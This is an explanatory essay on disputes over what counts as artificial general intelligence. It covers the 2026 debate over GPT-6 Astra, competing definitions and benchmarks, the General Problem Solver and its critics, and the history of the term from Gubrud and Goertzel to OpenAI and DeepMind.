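# What counts as artificial general intelligence: disputes over the word and tests of the capacity, from the General Problem Solver to 2026

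## What people disagree about when they disagree about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a machine with something like the breadth of human intelligence, rather than a program built for a single job such as playing chess. In September 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra, a model that ChatGPT's maker OpenAI had just released, was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was sceptical, and Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition was stable enough to judge the model by. Both spoke to the Australian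 outlet Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*.

The dispute predates Astra. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) described a field still hotly debating what AGI means, or whether it means anything coherent, while large companies and governments were already making decisions based on what they expected it to bring. More evidence does not seem to do much to resolve the dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that people who think AGI is here and people who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence.

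### Four questions in one word

Whether Astra is AGI depends on at least four questions: what property "AGI" refers to, how to measure it, how much of it is enough, and which humans to compare Astra with. Two people can agree on three of these and still disagree about Astra because they answer the fourth differently.

People disagree about which property makes a system AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is one of nine definitions compared in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI by learning. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.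 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), divides general intelligence into ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing machines with people on each. A system could have one of these properties without the others. A slow learner could in principle do most paid work if its makers had trained it on enough examples of that work, and a very quick learner might start out unable to do any of it. Aguilera Briones, comparing a similar trio of definitions, concludes that they describe three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

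People who agree on what property to measure can still disagree about how to measure it. Burnell and colleagues give a fairly detailed account of what they want to measure, but they report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good tests are public, so a model's training data may have included the answers. A model under test also runs inside software, called a harness, that controls what it sees, remembers and can do, and a better harness can raise the score. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that gain to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because its parts are increasingly hard to separate and because testing the model alone reveals little about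 the product people will use. These are all concerns about what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

People also disagree about how many human abilities a system must match. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would settle the case for anyone who thinks AGI must match every human mental ability. But OpenAI's charter and the standard set by Morris and colleagues both use the word "most", and under either of those the failure would count for very little. Burnell and colleagues are closer to Walsh, since they treat a score below the human median on even one of their ten faculties as a sign of significant weakness. Current systems are so uneven that the choice between "all" and "most" can decide whether they count as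 AGI.

People disagree at least as much about which humans a machine should be compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because a person who is average among translators is unlikely to be average among tax lawyers and statisticians as well, and probably no one reaches the median of skilled people on most cognitive tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) uses the smartest humans alive as the standard.

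| Where the standard appears | Which humans | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Outperforming them at most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Adults who have the relevant skill | At least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | A well-educated adult | Matching or exceeding that adult's versatility and proficiency |
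| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling | No single line; a profile across ten faculties |
| ARC Prize | For its latest test, about 500 members of the public | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human |
| A definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* | The smartest humans | Beating them at all cognitive skills |

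*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this variety that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition at all. It argues that people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. This conclusion seems too quick, because a vague comparison class is a reason to choose a specific one and state it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to do that in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using the population of the whole world.

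On their scale, a question's difficulty level is *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and the base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each step up. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The researchers estimate a separate base for each ability, because a step up in reasoning need not make success rarer by the same factor as a step up in knowledge. They can then convert levels in different abilities into shares of the world's people and compare them. The weak point is *p*, since nobody has tested the whole world. Romero and colleagues start from the results of real test-takers and prompt a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and language. Where they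 could check this method, by extrapolating from a subgroup to a full sample with known results, the best versions made small errors, but the worldwide figures remain estimates.

### Breadth and depth

Separating generality from level clears up much of the confusion. Generality, or breadth, is the range of things a system can do, and level, or depth, is how well it does them. The science journalist George Musser gives two extreme examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is deep and narrow because it is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were broad and shallow because people could ask them about nearly anything, but they were barely articulate.

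Morris and colleagues built a grid out of these two dimensions. It has two columns, narrow and general. Its rows rise from "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, through "Competent" and "Expert", at the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults, to two higher levels, the top one being "Superhuman", or better than all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold in the top row of the narrow column and nothing in the top row of the general column. Writing in September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging" in the general column. They also placed such models at "Competent" in the narrow column for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

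That double entry shows that breadth and depth are less independent than the calculator suggests. In the grid, a system's breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches some target level, so raising the target shrinks the breadth. The early chatbots were general by the standard of an unskilled person but narrow by the standard of a competent professional. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models were already AGI because they had the key property, generality. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough. The two sides could agree on what the chatbots did and still disagree about how well a system must perform a task for it to count toward generality.

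The grid is weak on breadth. It has only two grades, narrow and general, and as Scientific American noted in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, its inventors did not say which tasks to use or how many of them separate one grade from the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead treat generality as a matter of degree. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their scale has five levels, and the highest is for a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks in every domain.

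### Capacity and performance

Suppose a learner passes her driving test. Her performance is what she did on that route that morning. Her capacity is what she can do on roads where the examiner never saw her, such as at night, in snow or in a town with trams. The examiner cares about her capacity but can only watch her performance. The test usually works anyway, because people who can handle one set of roads can nearly always handle others. But if she had spent a year practising only that route, her pass would be much weaker evidence that she could drive elsewhere.

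A test score is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that does well on an exam designed for people can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises a related point that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019: test results measure skill, and developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. This is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions that no model has seen.

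Definitions of AGI divide along the same line. OpenAI's charter gives a performance definition, under which a system is AGI once it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, however it got there. ARC Prize gives a capacity definition, which treats general intelligence as an underlying ability and scores only as evidence for it. A system can meet a performance definition through extensive practice on a narrow set of tasks, unless the tasks that define it are chosen very carefully. Someone who holds a capacity definition can accept every score and still decline to call a system AGI, perhaps forever. ARC Prize did decline in September 2026, when Astra nearly completed its latest test under one of two set-ups, though the foundation had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

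The word "performance" is easy to misread here, because Morris and colleagues use it for depth. When contrasted with capacity, performance means what a system actually did on given tasks under given conditions, whether well or badly.

### Disputes about words

A dispute is verbal when the two parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. The philosopher David Chalmers starts from this idea in *Verbal Disputes* and takes his example from William James. A man walks rapidly around a tree. A squirrel on the trunk moves around it too, always facing him with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets from its front to its back. Two people who see this can disagree only about what "go round" means.

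Some of the argument over AGI is about what the term means. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, denies that today's models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet first. Each man can accept every fact about the models that the other relies on. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so.

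Walsh's hat, by contrast, concerns a question of fact, whether there are simple things that children can do and Astra cannot. Anyone could look for such things without using the term AGI. Mitchell finds a deeper factual disagreement. Many people who build AI hold starkly different views on the nature of intelligence from those who study it in humans and animals, and giving up the term would not reconcile them.

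### Superintelligence, consciousness and strong AI

People often confuse AGI with three related ideas. Superintelligence is intelligence beyond the human level, which AGI need not exceed. Consciousness is subjective awareness, which most definitions of AGI leave out because they concern what a system can do. "Strong AI", as the philosopher John Searle used the phrase in 1980, is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things, although some writers use it as another name for AGI. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

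### Six views

The debate includes six views. Some people hold that the dispute is about a word that everyone could drop without losing anything of substance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or in machines. Chollet and ARC Prize define general intelligence as a capacity to learn new things efficiently. Burnell and colleagues define it as a profile of human mental abilities, all of which a machine must match. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by results, which others look for in test scores as well as in paid work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that machines have already met the standard that the term originally set.

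## The General Problem Solver and what was general about it

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed a computer program they named the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the design in December 1958. All three men presented it at an international conference in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper in full that July.

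Newell, Shaw and Simon developed GPS from their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic. Its heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, were closely tied to logic. They then asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote GPS to reproduce the students' steps. GPS therefore had two purposes from the start: to find general mechanisms for solving problems and to understand how people solve them. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), which documents a later version, still gives both.

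### How the program worked

GPS works on problems that someone has described as objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a chess position or a logical formula. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move turns one chess position into the next. A problem is a starting object and a target, and a solution is a sequence of operators that leads from one to the other.

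Trying every sequence would take far too long, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. GPS narrows the search by comparing the object it has with the object it needs and looking for an operator that reduces the difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and in Computers and Automation they illustrated it with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and his car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff he needs one, which he can do by telephone. He treats each obstacle as a smaller problem and solves it the same way as the original one.

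The parent already knows that cars change distance and telephones let people communicate. GPS needs the same sort of knowledge, and for logic it comes in a grid that the paper calls a table of connections. The rows are kinds of difference, the columns are operators, and a mark in a cell means that the operator affects that difference. GPS also needs the differences ranked by how hard they are to remove. It works on the hard ones first, and can introduce new differences if they are easier than the one it is removing.

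GPS uses three kinds of goal. When the goal is to turn one object into another, GPS finds the most important difference between them and sets a goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks for a relevant operator and sets a goal of applying it. To apply an operator, it checks whether the object has the form the operator requires. If not, GPS has to turn the object into one that does, which is a goal of the first kind, so goals can nest to any depth.

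In one short run from the paper, GPS has to turn the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The letters can stand for any statements.

| What GPS has | Most important difference from the target | Rule that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the left instead of the right | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (If not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if" instead of "or" | Rewrite "if A, then B" as "not A, or B" |
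| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

In the second row, A stands for "not P", so "not A" is "not not P", which is P. The run took 16 goals, including one dead end. When GPS needed to remove the "if", the first rule it found in the table converts "or" into "and" or the reverse. That rule can't be applied to an "if", so GPS would have had to remove the "if" before using it. GPS rejected this goal because it was no easier than the one it was meant to serve, and went on to the next rule.

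Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a method for planning. GPS strips the details from a problem, solves the simplified version, and uses that solution as a plan for solving the original. In logic, the simplified version leaves out the connecting words and ignores the order of the letters. The formula "(if R, then not P) and (if not R, then Q)" becomes the two pairs PR and QR, and the task is to reach the pair PQ. The first of several plans GPS produced failed when it put the details back in. The second, which was to separate the two halves and then link them through R, led to a proof.

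### What it solved

The Paris paper applies GPS to two subjects, logic and trigonometry. In trigonometry it proved that (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1, using 33 goals. It used the same goal types and methods as in logic, and most of the same differences. People had to supply a description of algebraic expressions, a new list of rules, and a new way of deciding which rules were relevant to which differences.

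The authors explained in Computers and Automation that they called GPS general because they had separated its heuristics from the subject matter and could use the same heuristics on different subjects. This claim is fairly modest, since it means only that part of the program can stay the same when the subject changes. It leaves open how many subjects the program can handle and how well it does in them.

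The trigonometry run also shows a drawback of a general method. A student who has learned to reduce everything to sines and cosines would start by replacing tan *x* with sin *x*/cos *x*. GPS replaced it with 1/cot *x*, then replaced both cotangents, which left an awkward fraction to simplify. Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that the program followed the student's rule only in a cumbersome way. They thought it would eventually have to learn such rules, and that beyond a certain point most of its work would be discovering special heuristics for particular subjects. The only learning they had in view in 1959 was much narrower. They said it would not be difficult to write a program that worked out the table of connections by comparing the two sides of each rule.

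Some subjects also needed changes to the part of GPS that was supposed to stay the same. Solving an equation with one unknown required a new type of goal, and so did chess, where features of a position, such as control of the centre, matter more than its differences from a target position. Describing a problem in GPS's terms was much easier than getting GPS to solve it. The paper easily describes chess in terms of objects and operators, and does the same for computer programming, with the contents of the machine's memory as the objects and its instructions as the operators. But none of the chess or draughts programs of the time made essential use of GPS's main principle, which was to replace a goal with a set of easier ones.

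George Ernst, a doctoral student at Carnegie, carried out the fullest test of the program's range in his 1966 thesis, which became a book. In that book, *GPS*, Ernst and Newell (1969) gave a revised version of the program eleven kinds of task. The tasks included symbolic integration, proofs in a richer logic, parsing sentences, continuing a series of letters, measuring out water with jugs, and ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. GPS solved examples of most of them. One exception was the puzzle of crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which has no solution.

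GPS handled eleven kinds of task, a remarkable range for a program of the 1960s, but most of the tasks were small puzzles. Ernst and Newell wanted to see how far they could widen the program's range without making it weaker, and did not try to make it solve harder problems. The main obstacle was representing the tasks. A rule of logic rewrites a formula, whereas rowing a boat across a river changes who is on which bank, so GPS needed another way to describe operators like rowing. Every method in GPS then had to work with both kinds of description. For each task, a person still had to write out the objects, the operators and the differences, and rank the differences by difficulty.

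The Tower of Hanoi, another of the eleven tasks, shows how much of a solution this preparation can contain. Three disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Call the pegs A, B and C, and suppose the disks start on A and must end up on C. If the ranking treats the position of the largest disk as the most important difference, means-ends analysis goes as follows:

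1. The large disk has to go from A to C, so the other two must first be on B.
2. The medium disk has to go to B, so the small disk must first be on C.
3. The small disk goes to C, the medium disk to B, and the small disk on top of it.
4. The large disk goes to C.
5. The medium disk has to follow it, so the small disk goes to A, the medium disk to C, and the small disk on top of it.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible, with no wrong turns. The same method would do badly if the ranking put the smallest disk first. Once that disk was on C, moving it out of the way would bring back the difference ranked most important, so GPS would tend to reject the move. The person who ranks large disks above small ones therefore supplies much of the insight needed to solve the puzzle.

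### Why it was not general enough

John McCarthy, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence and named it, chose generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, but he was never satisfied with the text and didn't publish it. He returned to the subject in 1986 in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He argued that GPS had failed as a general problem solver because problems do not, in general, consist of transforming one expression into another by fixed rules, and because most of the knowledge people use to solve them is hard to express as such rules.

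The second reason is stronger. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already shown that many problems can be forced into the required form, and McCarthy noted that Soar, Newell's later system, had loosened the form by working with states that need not be expressions. Knowledge is harder to fit into the form. One of McCarthy's examples is the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one already heard. A person who hears tyres squeal but no crash can also use it to conclude that the cars missed each other. A table that links operators to the differences they reduce can accommodate the first use and perhaps the second, but explaining a silence does not involve reducing a difference.

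The nursery-school story has the same weakness. Newell, Shaw and Simon took it as a sign that GPS might one day manage everyday common-sense thinking. But the parent can reason this way because they already know about batteries, repair shops and telephones, and can pick out the few relevant facts from thousands. GPS would have needed someone to write all of this down beforehand.

McCarthy's own plan was to do roughly that, with a general database of common-sense facts, written in logic, that any program could consult. By 1986 he conceded that this too seemed elusive, because every fact he and his colleagues wrote down turned out to have exceptions. Birds can fly, but not if they are penguins, or dead, or have their feet encased in concrete. He still credited GPS with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject they were about. That was the generality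 claimed for GPS in 1959, but McCarthy denied that it was enough to make a general problem solver.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the name itself had done harm. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he attacked "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine, in a summary of the essay, defines as names that describe what programmers would like a program to do instead of what it does. GPS was one of McDermott's examples. He wrote that the initials had by then become a colourless label for a rather stupid program that solved puzzles, but that the full name had caused much needless excitement. He suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a better name.

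The duller name is quite accurate. The possible objects form a network linked by operators, and GPS searches it by using local features, namely the differences between the object it has and the one it needs, to choose its path. Shwartz (2020), in *Revisiting AI Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls that McDermott, a former colleague, wanted the whole field to adopt "humble, technical" names like this. People asked questions about a General Problem Solver that nobody would have asked about a network searcher, such as whether it could run a household or do an accountant's job, even though its creators had explained in print what they meant by "general". Some of the disappointment with GPS was therefore about a claim that the Paris paper did not make. McCarthy's objections, however, would apply to the program under any name.

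The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, argued that human problem-solving begins with seeing which features of a situation are essential, and that in programs like GPS the programmers had done this part themselves. GPS's planning method partly supports his argument. In logic, the method depends on knowing that a first sketch of a proof can ignore the order of the letters and the words that connect them, and people had written that knowledge into the description of the task. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) went further and declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence by programming computers with rules and facts had failed, though he added that this did not prove such AI impossible. His verdict covered only that approach, so it has little bearing on systems that learn from examples, as today's language models do.

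Newell increasingly worked on finding and removing the limitations that kept GPS and related early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). In *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom trace this work through to Soar, which they helped him build.

### Two standards from the same school

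Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines "general intelligent action" as action with the same scope of intelligence as people show. In any real situation, a system capable of it can behave in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

This is a capacity definition, written thirty years before the term AGI came into common use. It concerns what behaviour *can* occur in any real situation, including those nobody has tried, and names no task that a system must complete. Elsewhere in the lecture, Newell and Simon write that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite variations, difficulties and complexities in the task. They add that this is easy to overlook when a task is narrow, because its designers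 can foresee all the variations. GPS fell well short of the definition. It could pursue a goal through many steps, but only after a person had listed the objects, operators and differences, and real situations don't come with such a list.

The limits of speed and complexity make the definition more realistic, since people also fail when they have too little time or too much to keep track of. But Newell and Simon do not say how fast a system must be, or how complex a situation it must handle, to meet the definition. Two people could accept it and still disagree about a machine because one allowed it an hour for a problem and the other a week.

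Newell and Simon used the definition to state a hypothesis about physical symbol systems, a class of machines that includes ordinary computers. These machines hold physical patterns that can stand for things, and can create, change, copy and destroy arrangements of those patterns. The hypothesis is that any system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to have general intelligence. Newell and Simon stressed that this was an empirical claim and could be false. Their definition of general intelligent action does not depend on it, so someone who thinks intelligence requires a quite different kind of machine can still use the definition.

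Simon had set a different standard eleven years earlier, predicting in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. This is a performance standard despite the word "capable", because checking it means going through the jobs people do and seeing whether machines can do them. It is stricter than the standard in OpenAI's charter because it covers all work, not just most economically valuable work, but more lenient because machines need only do the work, not outperform people at it. The twenty years ran out in 1985. A year later, McCarthy remarked that Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success might have come true if GPS had turned out to be really general.

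Machines could meet either of Simon's standards without meeting the other. The forecast is about machines in the plural, so a large collection of specialised ones would fulfil it, with one for bookkeeping, another for surgery and so on, even if none could do anything outside its own job. The 1976 definition describes a single system that adapts to whatever situation it is in. Such a system might be too slow for surgery, or lose track of a large company's accounts, and still count as generally intelligent within its limits.

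## How the term AGI arose and who has used it

When Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action in 1976, most AI researchers were turning to narrower work. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. Funding agencies also wanted useful applications. Researchers increasingly built systems for a single purpose, such as recognising speech, and by the 1990s some of these were commercially successful.

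Some researchers thought the field had lost sight of its subject. The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complaining that it had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. People who still wanted to build them needed a new name for their goal, because "AI" now covered chess programs and speech recognisers.

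### Searle's "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" already existed, but John Searle had used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer can understand. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. His main examples of programs that supposedly understood came from Roger Schank's group at Yale. These programs answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant.

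Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

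In this argument, whether a machine understands what it does is separate from how many things it can do. Schank's programs could handle only a few kinds of story, yet the claim that they understood those stories was strong AI in Searle's sense. The argument applies equally to a program that can answer any question, so a machine might do everything people do and still understand nothing.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later used "strong AI" for something close to what people now call AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. "Strong AI" then had two meanings, which is one reason Goertzel avoided the term.

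### Gubrud's use in 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. He feared that tiny machines able to copy themselves could multiply a country's weapons within days or even hours. Two roughly equal powers would each fear falling a few doublings behind, so each would have a reason to start first.

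Gubrud thought AI could create much the same danger without nanotechnology. People limit how fast a country can arm, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". If machines replaced them, weapons production and even war could run automatically.

He therefore defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

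Gubrud's definition already includes replacing human workers and surpassing human beings, two ideas that people often treat as later additions. He argued that even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people, since it would never tire, could consult databases directly, and could be copied without twenty years of education.

### A replacement for "Real AI"

According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin did not know of this paper when they needed a title for a book in about 2002. The book was about approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, and its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

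The new phrase did not replace the old title at once. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss 2002), a chapter written for the book, still gave the book's title in August 2002 as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel misdates the book to 2005, when Springer in fact published it in November 2006, but Voss's chapter confirms the working title and the approximate date of the new phrase.

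Goertzel didn't love the phrase, but he preferred it to the alternatives. The opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built good specialised systems, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. "Artificial general intelligence" also recalled the psychologists' *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. But he had doubts about all three words, and objected to "general" because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Some systems could still be more general than others, and in a paper for a 2010 conference he defined generality separately from degree of intelligence.

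### What the early users meant

About forty researchers attended the first AGI workshop, in Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006. They did not agree on what AGI was, and the organizers did not press them to agree. In the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Wang (2007) wrote that it was "too early to conclude with any scientific definiteness" which conception of intelligence was correct. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) quotes this sentence and argues that after eighteen years researchers should at least be able to state a minimal consensus.

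Wang and Goertzel's introduction to the proceedings was clearer about the word "general". They wrote that an AGI would not be able to solve every kind of problem, but would have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This definition is based on capacity and does not mention human beings. They also replied to objections that people still make, including that general intelligence does not exist and that AGI is nothing but hype.

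The researchers started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, still without a shared definition. In the introduction to a 2012 volume, Wang and Goertzel called the precise definition of AGI "part of the subject matter of the AGI field". That is a reasonable position for a young science, since biologists could study life without first defining it. It works less well when a company puts the term in its mission, because outsiders then want to know whether the company has succeeded.

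The early users disagreed about how much an AGI should resemble a person. Some of the projects that Wang surveys try to copy the structure of the brain as faithfully as possible, while others look for principles that any rational agent would follow. The extreme case of the second kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. If humans are the model, "general" covers every problem that humans can solve, whereas for AIXI it covers every problem that a computer could solve in principle.

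They also gave learning different weight. Voss defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", and wanted a system that would improve its own thinking through self-directed learning. Gubrud required the ability to acquire knowledge, but cared most about whether the machine could take over a person's job. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) suggested that a robot graduating from university would be a fairly straightforward test of human-level AGI, but thought partial progress would be much harder to measure.

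The required level was not fixed either. Goertzel's 2014 survey describes the field's goal as general intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than" that of human beings. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He and his colleagues expected machines to surpass it eventually, but they did not require a system to do so to count as AGI.

### From conferences to companies

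Legg took the term into business when he founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Hassabis told an audience in the San Francisco area that he would talk about approaches to building AGI. He hesitated before saying the word, according to a magazine profile excerpted on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website. The profile describes AGI as a program that performs intellectual tasks "as well as, or better than, a human".

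Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million. A BBC article, reposted on a blog as *Do We REALLY Have a Long Way to Go* (2020), says that DeepMind often spoke of AGI in the early 2010s and promised machines just as smart as humans "across the board". A 2018 VentureBeat report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, likewise describes DeepMind's founding aim as systems that could perform any intellectual task a human can.

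OpenAI's charter of 2018 went further by requiring AGI to outperform humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* points out that the charter's definition also differs from Goertzel's and Chollet's in not explicitly emphasising generality. The definition covers only autonomy and performance at work. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI more simply in an essay, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

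By then the term had a much larger audience. The consulting firm McKinsey published *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, 2020), partly because so many business leaders were seeing alarming headlines. In January 2020, Fortune ran a cover story by the journalist Jeremy Kahn on the corporate race for AGI. His *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?* (Kahn, 2021) described the object of the race as "human-like or even superhuman A.I."

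Writers on catastrophic risk had also taken up the term. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) uses AGI for AI that exceeds human intelligence, and treats "superintelligence" and "strong AI" as synonyms. It cites Goertzel's 2014 survey for the term, although Goertzel had said only that such systems might eventually exceed human intelligence.

| Date | Who used the term | Audience | Level compared with people |
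|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | A nanotechnology conference | Rivals or surpasses the brain |
| 2007 | Wang and Goertzel | AI researchers | None given; potential to solve any problem |
| 2014 | Goertzel | AI researchers | Comparable, and perhaps eventually greater |
| 2018 | *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* | People concerned with catastrophic risk | Exceeds them |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | The public | Outperforms them at most economically valuable work |
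| 2020 | Berruti and colleagues | Business leaders | As capable of learning intellectual tasks |
| 2021 | Kahn | Business readers | Human-like or even superhuman |
| 2023 | Altman | The public | Generally smarter |

Definitions of AGI have drifted unevenly towards "better than people". Gubrud had already mentioned surpassing the brain at the start, and some companies still require only that AGI match people. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote a 2025 Google DeepMind definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". They also quote Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, who wrote that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI can match humans at all tasks.

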